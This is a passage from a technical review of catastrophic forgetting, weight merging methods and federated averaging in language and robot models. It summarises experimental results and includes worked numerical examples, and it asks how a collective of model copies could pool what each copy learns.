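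Shenfeld and colleagues found that the size of a weight change only weakly predicts how much damage it does, perhaps because a real loss is much steeper in some directions than others. If a loss curved equally in every direction, the damage near its optimum would grow with the square of the step length, so a step 250 times as long would do about 60,000 times the damage.

The tiny cosines between the reinforcement learning updates are less informative, because two random directions in a space of 1.5 billion dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.00003. The updates were therefore about as unrelated as random directions, which doesn't show that they avoided the directions that mattered for other tasks.

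*SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* also points to sparsity. Only about 20% of the weights changed by more than 0.00001 in reinforcement learning, compared with 93% in supervised training. But in their own experiments, Shenfeld and colleagues traced the sparsity to the number format bfloat16, which stores only two or three significant digits and so rounds away very small changes. When they repeated the training in a more precise format, the sparsity vanished and performance stayed the same. The sparsity is therefore probably a by-product of small changes and not a separate protection.

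### A robot model that barely forgot

In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-weight model to control a simulated robot arm, one task at a time. They used reinforcement learning with LoRA and did nothing to protect earlier tasks. On one set of tasks, average success rose from 57% to 81.2%, while training on all the tasks together reached 85.8%. Forgetting averaged 0.3 percentage points.

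The result held when the task order, the camera position or the simulator changed, and forgetting stayed low in a sequence of 30 tasks. Doubling the training on the weakest task closed the gap to joint training where that gap was largest. The classic remedies for forgetting didn't help. EWC reached only 66.1% because its penalty made new tasks harder to learn, and replay of expert demonstrations reached 80.2%.

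Hu and colleagues then removed one ingredient at a time:

| Version | Average forgetting (points) | Final success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3 | 81.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning | 78.7 | 29.9 |
| Small network with 12 million weights | 11.4 | 13.1 |
| Training all the weights, without LoRA | 40.9 | 7.3 |

The small network's forgetting score understates the damage because the network barely learned some tasks in the first place. Its success rate ended almost 54 points below where it started.

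LoRA is not always necessary to prevent forgetting, nor is it always enough. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* found little forgetting in language models when reinforcement learning changed all the weights, while Riemer and colleagues found severe forgetting when supervised training used LoRA. In the robot model, forgetting was still only 0.6 points with a version of LoRA that had far more capacity. On average, this version changed each layer in about as many directions as ordinary training did. In ordinary training, however, the number varied much more between layers. Some layers changed in a great many directions, and Hu and colleagues suspect that those layers lost the old skills.

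They also suggest why such small adapters can store what a model learns through reinforcement learning. A score for success or failure gives at most one bit of information per attempt, so 50,000 attempts give at most 50,000 bits, while LoRA added about 100 million weights. An example answer contains far more than one bit, and supervised training optimizes the model to reproduce all of it.

A collective's work would be more varied than these tasks, which all used the same kind of robot arm and the same set of movements. The model also received a written instruction identifying each task, and it started with a fair amount of skill at most of them.

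### Maths skills that later training damaged

Ding and colleagues, whose joint model fell short of the specialists in maths and code, also trained a 4-billion-parameter model in stages, using reinforcement learning throughout and continuing each stage until the model stopped improving. The table shows the model's scores after each stage and after a short final round of extra maths training.

| Latest stage | Maths | Code | Question answering | Creative writing |
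|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 43.19 | 29.57 | 60.64 | 82.44 |
| Code | 59.63 | 52.67 | 60.89 | 82.40 |
| Maths | 66.49 | 50.69 | 60.52 | 81.44 |
| Question answering | 59.90 | 50.99 | 62.34 | 81.79 |
| Creative writing | 57.66 | 50.47 | 62.34 | 86.52 |
| Maths refresher | 66.04 | 51.05 | 62.49 | 85.96 |

The maths score fell from 66.49 to 57.66 over the two stages after maths training. This was lower than before the maths stage, so later training had erased all of that stage's net gain. The code score fell by only about 2 points over three later stages. These were single runs, but the fall of almost 9 points in maths is much larger than the usual differences between methods in this field.

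Standard warning signs would not have revealed this. The maths and question-answering gradients were nearly at right angles, which did not indicate a problem, although Ding and colleagues measured the angle during joint training, not during the separate stages. The weight changes were also small, with 77% to 89% of weights moving by less than 0.0000001 in models trained on one domain each.

Training on different domains also changed mostly different neurons. For each domain, Ding and colleagues listed the 10% of neurons that training had changed most. They measured the overlap between two lists as the number of neurons on both divided by the number on at least one. The overlap was below 0.19 for every pair of domains, compared with about 0.05 expected for two random lists.

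They then listed the 10% of neurons that were most active in each domain. The overlap between maths and question answering was 0.515, so about two thirds of the neurons on each list were also on the other. Training on question answering can therefore change neurons that the model uses to solve maths problems, even if maths training barely changed them. Creative writing shared the fewest active neurons with the other domains, and training on it harmed maths less than training on question answering did.

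Sharing neurons can also help. The code stage raised the maths score by 16 points, and when training on code and maths changed the same neurons, the changes were usually in similar directions. For maths and question answering, the changes tended to oppose each other in some early layers and agree in some later ones.

Ding and colleagues tested this explanation by undoing selected parts of the question-answering update. They chose neurons that both domains used and that question-answering training had changed a lot, against the direction of the maths training. Restoring the earlier weights in 1.3% of the model recovered 20% of the lost maths accuracy, while restoring a random 1.3% recovered none. Restoring a larger selection, 9.8% of the model including attention weights, recovered 57% and lowered the question-answering score by only 0.13 points.

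Curvature helps explain how such a small part of the update could do so much harm. At the end of the maths stage, the curvature of the maths loss was 4.5 to 7.4 times as high along the selected part of the update as along comparable random directions. Partway through question answering, the ratio had dropped to 1.3 to 2.2, and by the end the curvature along the selected direction was negative. The measurements therefore suggest that the maths loss was highly sensitive to this part of the update at the start of question answering, but they don't account for all the harm.

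### Why right angles are not a safety check

Staged reinforcement learning preserved old skills in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* but damaged maths ability in Ding and colleagues' experiment. Both studies reported nearly orthogonal updates or gradients, so near-orthogonality can't explain the difference. The models, data and length of training all differed, and it isn't clear which of these caused the different outcomes.

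A cosine computed over the whole model can miss conflict in one part of it, because agreement elsewhere can offset that conflict. If two gradients strongly agree in one layer and equally strongly conflict in another, the cosine can be zero, but the conflict may still harm a skill that depends on the second layer.

A more basic problem is that the cosine measures the angle between two tasks' updates but does not measure how sensitive the old task is to the new update. An update at right angles to the old task's update can still greatly harm the old task if its loss curves sharply in the direction of the new update.

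Hu and colleagues used a more relevant measure, the average curvature of the original skills along the new task's gradient. It was 0.02 for the large robot model and 0.16 for the small one, which fits their results. But they divided each figure by the largest sensitivity of any weight in the same model, so one unusually sensitive weight in the large model could make that model look safer than it was. A developer who has kept tests of the old tasks can apply the update to a copy of the model and run those tests.

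### Lost access or lost knowledge

A low score on an old task can mean that the model has lost what it learned, or that it still has that knowledge but can't use it. Hetherington and Seidenberg made an early attempt to distinguish the two by measuring how quickly a network relearned the old task. French reports that networks that seemed to have completely forgotten a task could often relearn it very quickly, but that later researchers also found deeper forgetting.

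In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), a model's accuracy on its first task fell from nearly 100% to around 10% after 150 training steps on a second task. Brief retraining at that point restored accuracy to almost 100%, and brief retraining at the end of the second task restored it to 96%. Because it recovered so quickly, the model had probably retained some of what it learned from the first task.

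In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) observed a language model partly recover facts it seemed to have forgotten, without retraining on them. They taught the model invented biographies from two groups, A and B, and then trained it on new people whose answers resembled those in group B. Recall of group A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts, partly returned as training continued, and later declined slowly. The model never saw group A again, so the facts it recovered must still have been stored when recall collapsed.

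Their explanation starts from what all the facts share, such as the wording of questions about a person. Early training on the new facts shifts the internal representations of all such questions in the same direction, towards the kind of answer that is now usually right. Answers of that kind then outrank group A's answers, although in a simplified version of the model most of group A's answers still rank first among answers of their own kind. Once the model has learned the individual new facts, the shared shift starts to interfere, and further training removes it.

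The slow decline has a separate cause. Each new fact also slightly changes the representations of particular old facts, and these changes accumulate. When the new answers resembled those of both groups, the model lost old facts gradually, without a collapse. Palit and colleagues eliminated the collapse in their own model by subtracting the common shift. They also restored old facts in a pretrained language model by removing a single direction from each weight update. Both operations could restore only facts that the weights still contained.

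The effect of the maths refresher in Ding and colleagues' experiment fits lost access to the skill better than complete erasure. The same pattern appeared in a model from the Phi family, with a smaller drop. Their theory offers a reason why repair is fast. When a model retrains on an old task, each step removes a fixed share of the error in a steep direction, and the steeper the direction, the larger the share. If each step removes 10%, 12% of the error remains after 20 steps. Retraining therefore works fastest in the same directions where a small update can do a lot of damage.

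But a refresher also teaches the skill again, so we can't tell from a recovered score how much of it had survived. General maths is also a favourable case, because practice on some problems helps with others. Practice on one client's procedures won't bring back another client's unless the model still has them. If such procedures erode as the individual facts did in Palit and colleagues' work, a collective would have to teach them again from the original material.

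### What a collective must keep

Ding and colleagues knew that the model's maths needed repair because they had kept testing it. A collective would need a test for every lesson that mattered, and would have to keep running those tests after unrelated updates. An average score is a poor substitute. Between the end of the maths stage and the end of training, the model's average over all four domains fell only from 64.8 to 64.3, because a gain in creative writing offset most of the loss in maths.

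For the repair, the collective would also need old problems and a way to score attempts if it used reinforcement learning, or example answers if it used supervised training. Retraining only what has deteriorated can be enough. The maths refresher gave an average of 66.4, compared with 65.8 for replaying all four domains, though a difference that small may be chance. Creative writing lost about half a point, so the collective would have to rerun the other tests after a repair.

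Replaying saved attempts can help even before a model moves on to another task. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) examines how a model can lose solutions to some problems while it is still training on others of the same kind. Replaying the model's earlier successful attempts led to higher final training scores in all six plotted maths and coding settings, and preserved more of the solutions it could find with many tries.

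Old copies of the weights are worth keeping too. Ding and colleagues could undo part of the question-answering update only because they still had the model from before it. An old copy can also replace some missing data. *CFA* (2026) runs the old model once on a fixed set of inputs, saves its output probabilities and penalises the new model for departing from them. This protects only the old behaviour that the chosen inputs elicit.

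Customers may not let a developer keep their data, and methods that work without it have limits. Luo and colleagues reduced forgetting by restricting how much later training could change the weights that had moved most during earlier tasks. This can slow forgetting, but it can't restore what the model has already forgotten. The open web text that Riemer and colleagues used can protect general knowledge, but it doesn't contain a customer's unwritten procedures. If a developer has deleted both the examples and the tests for such a procedure, it may not notice when the model forgets the procedure, and it will have no data for teaching it again.

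## Experiments that merge separately trained weights

Arithmetic on the finished weights is the least compute-intensive way to combine what separately trained copies of a model have learned. Suppose three specialists, A, B and C, started from the same base model with only four weights. The table shows each specialist's task vector, followed by the change each merging method would make to the base.

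| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist A | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Specialist B | 0 | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Specialist C | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Plain average | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Task arithmetic, scale 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| TIES | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Plain averaging adds up the three changes to each weight and divides by three. Task arithmetic multiplies the total by a scale that the developer chooses, so a scale of 1/3 gives the plain average. TIES, a method from 2023, takes three steps:

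1. Trim each task vector by keeping only its largest changes. Keeping half of them here removes every change of 0.1 or −0.1.
2. Elect a sign for each weight by adding up the remaining changes. For weight 2 the total is 0.6 − 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, so the sign is positive.
3. Average only the changes that have the elected sign. For weight 2 this gives (0.6 + 0.3)/2 = 0.45. Each of the other weights has only one change left, which goes in at full size.

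The developer can also scale the result before adding it to the base. TIES preserves more of each specialist's changes than averaging does, but it moves weight 2 in the opposite direction from the one B learned. If B's skill depends on that weight, the merged model may lose the skill. A related method, DARE, sets randomly chosen changes to zero and enlarges the rest to compensate. If it drops 90%, it multiplies the others by ten.

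Averaging cuts A's change to weight 1 from 0.9 to 0.3, even though neither of the other specialists moves that weight in the opposite direction. This is the dilution described earlier, in which an average of K unrelated specialists keeps only 1/K of each task vector. The merged model's distance from the base shrinks less, to 1/√K of each specialist's distance if the task vectors are at right angles and equally long. An average of 12 such specialists is therefore 29% as far from the base as each specialist, but contains only 8% of each task vector.

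Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* that averaging works because the specialists share a starting point. Two networks trained from different random weights can perform the same computation with their hidden units in a different order, so averaging them would blend units with unrelated functions. Copies of one base model keep the same order. Their weights also stay fairly close together, which limits how much averaging can increase the loss. On any task, the loss of the average of two models exceeds the mean of their two losses by at most L/8 times the squared distance between their weights, where L is the highest curvature of the loss.

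This bound doesn't guarantee that the merged model keeps a specialist's skill. If a law specialist has a loss of 0.2 on legal questions and a poetry specialist has a loss of 1.0 on the same questions, the bound allows the merged model to have a loss of 0.6, even when the two specialists are very close.

### Merges that went well

In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024) merged specialists built on Google's PaLM-2 at four sizes, from 1 to 64 billion weights. They trained specialists in eight kinds of language task, such as summarising and classifying sentiment, and merged two, four, six or eight at a time. One set of specialists started from the pretrained model and another from a version that already followed instructions. A score of 1 means the merged model matched the specialists on their own tasks.

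At 8 billion weights, merging eight specialists instead of two lowered the score from 0.66 to 0.39 when the specialists were fine-tuned from the pretrained model, but only from 0.91 to 0.86 when they were fine-tuned from the instruction-tuned model. Larger models usually merged better. In the instruction-tuned model with 64 billion weights, all the methods Yadav and colleagues tried, including plain averaging, did about equally well. They suggest that such large models have so much spare capacity, relative to the fine-tuning data, that the choice of merging method matters less. Merges of more than six large instruction-tuned specialists beat joint training on kinds of task that none of the specialists had been trained on.

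A score of 0.86 is less impressive if the base model was already good at the tasks. If the base had scored 0.80, for example, the merged model would have kept only 30% of the specialists' improvement. The instruction-tuned model's advantage over the pretrained one may partly reflect a higher starting score.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, looked for a formula that predicts the benefit of adding specialists. They trained specialists in nine domains (five areas of maths, three sciences and code) on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, and evaluated 10,866 merged models. The average loss closely followed

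loss = L∞ + A/(k + b)

where k is the number of specialists, L∞ is a floor and b is a small correction. Larger models had lower floors, and A tended to shrink as well. If b is zero, merging five specialists removes 80% of the gap between a single specialist's loss and the floor, and merging nine removes 89%. Most of the benefit came from the first five or six.

To explain the formula, they treat the specialists' task vectors as random draws with a common mean. The average of k draws has 1/k the variance of a single draw, and where the loss curves upwards, lower variance means lower loss.

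As in the earlier argument about variance, averaging keeps what the specialists have in common and dilutes what only one of them learned. Here DeepSeek-R1 wrote all the solutions the specialists trained on, so they probably all picked up its way of reasoning. The loss curve doesn't measure how well the merged model retains what each specialist alone learned. It averages over many choices of specialists and over all nine domains, so at k = 1 an algebra specialist is evaluated mostly on subjects it never trained on.

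*A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) collected 12 fine-tuned versions, all published by other people, of each of four base models with 3 to 8 billion weights. It then merged random selections of versions that shared a base model. Across 16 general benchmarks, models merged by task arithmetic beat the base model 49% of the time when two were merged, 88% when four were merged and every time when six or more were merged. The individual fine-tuned models beat their base only 25% of the time.

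The gains were small, averaging about 1 percentage point when all 12 models were merged. The software divided the sum of the task vectors by their number, so this version of task arithmetic was just averaging. The task vectors were also nearly at right angles, so averaging removed most of each one. Varying the scale from 0.1 to 1.9 therefore made almost no difference. When Hitit and colleagues turned off the division, accuracy fell quickly as the scale increased.

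These results are good evidence that averaging many public models is safe and can slightly improve general ability. They are much weaker evidence that the merged model kept each model's abilities. One of the Llama models was built to evaluate offers from the television programme *Shark Tank*, and none of the 16 benchmarks tests whether the merged model can still do that.

In a separate test, Hitit and colleagues merged three maths models with three medical models. The result did about as well in each subject as a merge of only that subject's three models. They conclude that the two domains barely interfered. But two merges that both stay close to the base model would also score alike, and the comparison didn't include the six individual models.

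### Merges that collapsed

Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) merged the maths and coding specialists of Qwen2.5-7B in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, the base model scored 82.8, the maths specialist 84.4 and the coding specialist 81.8. The model merged from these three by task arithmetic scored only 22.0.

The merge shrank the longer task vector to match the length of the other, then added only a quarter of each to the base model. When Lee and colleagues added half of each, the plain average, the model solved no GSM8K problems. With a quarter of each, TIES did better, scoring 67.2, but was still far below the base model.

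The experiments covered 22 merges of two to eight specialist models from four model families. Seven merges were destructive, scoring at least 14 points below the base model on an average of six benchmarks. The other 15 scored close to the base model or above it.

Lee and colleagues measure interference as the variance of the specialists' changes to each weight, which is the mean of the squared changes minus the square of the mean change. In the example with three specialists, the changes to weight 1 are 0.9, 0 and 0. Their mean square is 0.27 and their squared mean is 0.09, so the variance is 0.18. For weight 2, where B opposes the others, the variance is only 0.14. Any difference between specialists therefore counts as interference, including a large change that only one of them made.

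To score a merge in advance, they average the variance over the merged weights, divide by the number of specialists, take the square root and multiply by the scale of the merge. If the differences between specialists were pure noise, the score would estimate how much noise the merge adds to the base. They used their first nine merges to choose a threshold above which they expected a merge to be destructive, then predicted the outcomes of 14 new merges.

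The score correctly classified all nine of the harmless new merges and three of the five destructive ones, for 12 correct predictions out of 14. Always predicting "harmless" would have been right nine times, so the score's advantage was the three collapses it predicted. Two of these involved the Qwen2.5 coding specialist again, and the third involved a pair that Lee and colleagues had trained themselves.

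The best evidence that further training can make specialists harder to merge comes from two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, one trained on Japanese web pages and the other on biomedical abstracts. After a billion tokens each, the merged model scored 55.4, close to the base model's 56.1. Both specialists were then trained on about another billion tokens at five times the learning rate. Each became better at predicting text in its own domain, but the merged model's score fell to 35.8.

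Variance may not be what causes collapse. The mean squared change, which is variance without the squared mean subtracted, correctly identified which of the 22 merges collapsed, while variance misclassified two. One of those two combined the coding specialist with its own instruction-tuned version. Both models had changed the base in almost the same way, so variance was low, yet the merged model scored 39.3, compared with 68.1 for the base. Conflict between tasks can hardly explain this drop. The merge applied about half of the large change the models shared, and only in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. The attention layers kept the base model's weights, and this mismatch may have caused some of the drop.

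Sign conflict, which TIES tries to resolve, was usually greater in harmless merges than in harmful ones, measured as the share of variance that came from weight changes with opposite signs. A likely reason is that brief fine-tuning on unrelated tasks makes tiny changes, which do little harm even though their signs often disagree by chance. The maths and coding specialists' weights had moved much further from the base model, and partly in the same direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.26 between their changes.

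Lee and colleagues also propose a repair called PRISM. It averages the task vectors, shrinks every entry by a threshold based on the variance, and sets entries below the threshold to zero. In the merge of the maths and coding specialists, it kept 0.1% of the averaged vector's entries and 2.2% of its length. The mean score across six benchmarks recovered from 49.5 to 67.8, just short of the base model's 68.0. Shrinking the whole averaged vector to the same length gave 68.1.

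So the repair mostly restores the base model. On a harder maths test, MATH-500, the base scored 38.2, the maths specialist 53.6 and the repaired merge 30.2. But the repaired merge scored 1 to 3 points higher than the base on one set of coding tests.

### Collapse on single tasks

A merge can also fail on one task while doing well on others. In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained specialists in eight language-understanding tasks, then merged them. When they averaged the specialists built on Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy on sentiment classification fell only from 97.1% to 95.1%, but accuracy on WNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 84.5% to 12.7%.

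WNLI has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. The merged model's score of 12.7% suggests that it gave systematically wrong or unusable answers, perhaps because it had adopted another task's labels or format. It may still have had the underlying ability.

They also merged LoRA specialists built on Mistral-7B in 25 random groups of eight. In about two thirds of the groups, performance on the worst task fell more than 30% below that of that task's specialist. Only one group stayed within 10% of the specialists on every task.

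The losses depended much more on the tasks than on the merging method, although DARE was often far worse than the others. Cao and colleagues then merged 28 pairs of specialists and looked for measures that could predict the losses. None of the four measures of conflict between the weights had a statistically significant correlation with the losses. The distance between the specialists' hidden states (the internal numbers they compute from the same inputs) had a significant correlation for four of the five merging methods.

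They argue that this distance limits merging. If two specialists' hidden states are a distance Δ apart, no merged model's hidden state can be closer than Δ/2 to both. But this limit applies to matching both specialists on the same input. It doesn't rule out a merged model that acts like the law specialist on legal questions and like the poetry specialist on poems, which is all the merged model has to do.

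In one group, replacing the worst task with more compatible ones reduced the worst loss from 70.8% to less than 20%. This may help a developer who can choose what to merge, but a collective that needs what was learned from the replaced task would still have to find another way to include it.

### Training specialists to interfere less

Specialists could be easier to merge if each one changed the base model's behaviour only on its own task. To achieve this, Ramesh, Stoica and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Not to Interfere*, train each specialist further before the merge. The specialist learns to reproduce its original output probabilities on inputs from its own task, and those of the base model on inputs from the other tasks.

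One test of the idea used a specialist in reading house numbers from photographs. Adding the full task vectors of seven other vision specialists reduced its accuracy from 97.6% to 41.0%, but when those seven had received the extra training, accuracy fell only to 94.9%. Most of the original drop in accuracy therefore came from side effects of the task vectors that were unnecessary for their own tasks.

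The method also helped with larger merges but did not remove all the losses. For the smaller of two vision models, task arithmetic averaged 71.1% on eight tasks and 61.3% on 20, while the specialists averaged above 91% on both sets. With the extra training, the best merge reached 89.8% on eight tasks and 84.3% on 20. These vision models kept a separate output module for each task, so the task was always specified.

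The extra training needs example inputs from every task, though not the correct answers. Copies working for different clients would have to share some of their clients' requests or find good substitutes, so the method loses part of merging's main advantage over joint training. Each specialist would also need inputs from tasks the collective takes up later.

### How the good and bad results fit together

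How far the merged model moves from the base explains much of the disagreement. When Lee and colleagues added an instruction-tuned model to the maths and coding merge, the collapse disappeared and the average rose to 68.6. Their procedure shrinks every task vector to the length of the shortest, and the interference score fell a hundredfold. Adding the third model seems to have prevented the collapse by removing nearly all of what the first two contributed.

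The kind of training matters because it affects this distance. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned up to eight specialists of their own with the same recipe, and every merged model stayed within a point of the base model's score. The maths and coding specialists that collapsed had gone through long additional pretraining.

Reinforcement learning usually changes the weights much less than supervised fine-tuning, so its specialists may be better candidates for merging. In *To Mix or To Merge*, the best merge of such specialists nearly matched joint training, though plain averaging trailed it by 7.5 points. Averaging K specialists shrinks each one's changes to 1/K of their size, but when the changes are small, a developer can add them at full size instead. Small changes can still do harm, however. Ding and colleagues' model lost much of its maths skill despite such changes being small.

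The studies also use different baselines. In the earlier legal example, the base model scored 40% and the specialist 70%. Hitit and colleagues would count a merged model that scored 45% as a success because it beat the base model. Lee and colleagues would count it as harmless, and Cao and colleagues would record a 36% loss relative to the specialist. The pooling claim has to be tested against the specialists, and by that standard many of the merges counted as harmless may have lost most of what the specialists learned.

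Averages over tasks hide further losses. Ramesh and colleagues used task arithmetic, without the extra training, to merge five specialist models built on Llama-3.1-8B, and the average score fell only from 66.5 to 65.1. But the instruction-following score fell from 60.8 to 48.8, and a rise in the safety score from 84.6 to 90.9 offset about half of that drop in the average.

A merged model can score well on every task and still lose some of what the specialists learned. With the extra training and AdaMerging, a method that tunes how much each specialist contributes, the merged Llama model scored 60.1 on instruction following, almost the same as the specialist. But it succeeded on only 78.7% of the requests that the specialist had handled correctly, and offset these failures by succeeding on requests that the specialist had failed. The benchmark score doesn't reflect this change, which matters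 to a client who needs a procedure that the merged model now gets wrong.

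## Experiments that average models repeatedly during training

A collective could average its copies' weights again and again. Under the 2026 proposal for agents that diverge and merge, each copy would learn from its own work and then start again from the average. Engineers at Google developed this kind of training for phones, so that people could improve a shared model without uploading what they typed. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, called the method federated averaging. It repeats these steps:

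1. A server sends the current weights to a random selection of workers.
2. Each worker trains on its own data, starting from those weights.
3. The workers send their new weights back.
4. The server averages the weights, counting each worker in proportion to its number of examples, and starts the next round from the average.

A round with one step per worker is equivalent to one step of pooled training. With more steps per round, McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication. As in one-time merging, the workers need to start from the same weights. Averaging two digit-recognition networks gave a better model than either one if they had started from the same random weights, but a bad model if they had started from different ones.

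### Client drift

When workers have different data and train for many steps between averages, each moves towards the weights that suit its own data. The average then moves towards the midpoint of these optima, which is usually not the best point for the combined data. In *SCAFFOLD*, Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019) call this client drift and prove that it slows federated averaging even if every worker takes part in every round and computes its gradients exactly.

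Suppose one worker has the loss ½(w − 1)² and another has the loss 5(w + 1)². If each trains to its own optimum, they reach 1 and −1. Averaging them gives w = 0, where the total loss is 5.5. Training on the sum of the two losses instead gives w = −9/11, or about −0.82, where the total loss is about 1.82. Averaging does worse because it weights the two workers equally, even though the second worker's loss rises ten times as fast as w moves away from its optimum.

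The table shows the final weight that repeated averaging converges to if both workers use a learning rate of 0.01. The last column gives the number of averages needed to cover 99% of the distance to that weight.

| Local steps between averages | Final w | Total loss | Averages needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.82 | 1.82 | 82 |
| 10 | −0.74 | 1.85 | 10 |
| 100 | −0.22 | 3.76 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 5.50 | 1 |

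Averaging after every step removes the drift entirely but requires the most communication. Averaging after every ten steps removes more than 99% of the extra loss with about an eighth of the exchanges. In the last row, more rounds would not help because both workers return to their own optima each time.

Repeated averaging helps much more when one set of weights can solve every task. In the earlier two-weight model with a clear task label, averaging the specialists once moved v only halfway to its ideal value of 1. If both specialists train from that average to zero loss and are averaged again, v rises to ¾, and another round raises it to ⅞. The loss on each task falls from 0.25 to 0.06 and then 0.016. With the fainter label, ten rounds reduce the loss from 0.64 to about 0.01. Repeated averaging can therefore recover a joint solution that a single average misses, even with long training between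 rounds.

Removing drift doesn't remove negative transfer. At the pooled optimum of w = −0.82, the first worker's loss is 1.65, compared with zero if it had trained alone. Its loss is lower even at the drifted average of w = 0, where it is 0.5.

### Early losses and a correction

In early experiments, drift could greatly reduce accuracy. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data*, divided three datasets (handwritten digits, small photographs and spoken keywords) among ten workers. When they divided the examples at random, federated averaging did about as well as pooled training. When each worker had examples of only one class, accuracy fell by up to 11 percentage points on digits, 51 on photographs and 55 on keywords. With two classes per worker, the largest drops were about 2, 16 and 15 points.

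A worker that sees only cats can reach a very low loss by answering "cat" every time, so this test is harsher than most real divisions of work. The improvement from adding one more class suggests that even a small overlap between workers' data helps a lot. Zhao and colleagues also gave every worker the same small set of examples from all the classes. Sharing 5% of the data this way raised accuracy on the photographs by about 30 points. A collective could do something similar by mixing a sample of everyone's work into each copy's training, if its clients allowed it.

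Karimireddy and colleagues' SCAFFOLD method corrects drift without sharing examples. Each worker keeps an estimate of its own gradient, and the server keeps the average of these estimates. At every local step, the worker subtracts its own estimate from its gradient and adds the average.

In the example above, the two gradients at w = 0 are −1 and 10, and their average is 4.5. The first worker would normally increase w. With the correction, its gradient becomes −1 + 1 + 4.5 = 4.5, so it decreases w, as pooled training would. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025) explains that the ideal correction makes every worker's corrected gradient zero at the shared optimum. With ten steps between averages, the corrected workers therefore settle at −0.82 instead of −0.74. The correction is less useful when workers train for longer between averages, because the estimates go out of date. With 100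 steps between averages at the same learning rate, the workers in this example overshoot by more each time and never settle.

### Language models that average every few hundred steps

Much larger models have trained well despite differences in data between workers. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) trained a language model with 150 million weights on web text. Eight workers each took 500 steps between averages, for 128 rounds. The researchers divided the text among the workers at random in one version, and gave each worker a different group of similar texts in another.

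Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 15 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens. The final perplexity was 15.02 with different groups of text and 15.08 with random ones. With 4 to 64 workers, the two versions differed by at most 0.11. Ordinary training on the same amount of data, with eight times the usual batch size, reached 15.30. Averaging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%.

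DiLoCo treats the workers' average change as a gradient and applies momentum, which carries some of the movement from earlier rounds into the next. This did better than plain averaging, possibly because momentum offsets the dilution that averaging causes. With DiLoCo's learning rate of 0.7 and momentum of 0.9, each round's average change keeps moving the shared weights in later rounds, and its total effect is about seven times its own size.

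The result provides little evidence about training on different tasks, because every worker was predicting web text. Douillard and colleagues list the use of a single task as a limitation. They also measured perplexity on web text as a whole, so the model could have lost much of what one worker learned about a rare subject with hardly any effect on the score.

Google researchers have since used the approach on larger models. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 9 billion weights on text and images, using eight groups of processors that didn't wait for one another. A 5-billion-weight model averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks and 58.8 on vision benchmarks, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for ordinary training. Each group had its own portion of the training mixture, but the groups weren't learning different tasks.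 They synchronised each part of the model every 24 steps.

Copies with different jobs would also finish at different times. In *HeLoCo*, Al Asif, Diem and colleagues (2026) gave each of five workers a different language and applied each update as soon as it arrived. The final loss was 6.50 when the workers were equally fast, and 7.64 after the same total number of steps when four of them were 15 times slower than the fifth. Waiting for all five workers instead gave a loss of 6.62.

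Slow workers send changes computed from outdated weights. But in the most uneven case, the fast worker would also have supplied about 79% of the updates, so the other languages may have had too little training. The models had only 15 million weights, and a loss of 6.50 corresponds to a perplexity of about 665, so they had barely learned to predict text. The experiment is weak evidence about how much delay would hurt a capable model.

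### Workers with different tasks

In *ColD Fusion*, Don-Yehiya, Venezian and colleagues (2022) studied a setup closer to a collective whose members do varied work. They used 35 datasets for language tasks, such as recognising sentiment and judging whether one sentence follows from another. In each of 30 rounds, eight contributors separately fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model, on different datasets, and the researchers then averaged the resulting models.

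The researchers then froze the shared weights and trained only a new output layer for each dataset. The model did better than one trained jointly on all the datasets, and nearly as well as separate copies of RoBERTa fully fine-tuned on each. It also did much better on datasets it had trained on than on new ones, so the shared weights had kept information specific to those datasets. When they instead used the model as a starting point for further fine-tuning, it beat the original RoBERTa by 2.33 points, compared with 1.62 for joint training and 0.92 for a single merge.

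This is good evidence that repeated merging can combine different tasks, with two reservations. The new output layers learned from labelled examples, so the shared weights didn't have to contain each complete skill. And with eight datasets per round, each dataset was used about seven times on average, so contributors had repeated chances to restore what earlier averaging had weakened.

A robot experiment shows how much the result can depend on the model. Duan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Open Testbed for Federated Fine-Tuning…*, divided 40 simulated tasks among eight workers, five each, with no overlap. The workers trained on example movements and usually averaged their weights every 250 steps. The table gives the success rate (%) over all 40 tasks.

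| Model | Weights | Pooled training | Federated averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 3.2 billion | 97.0 | 97.5 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 3.1 billion | 96.75 | 91.0 |
| SmolVLA | 0.45 billion | 90.0 | 75.25 |

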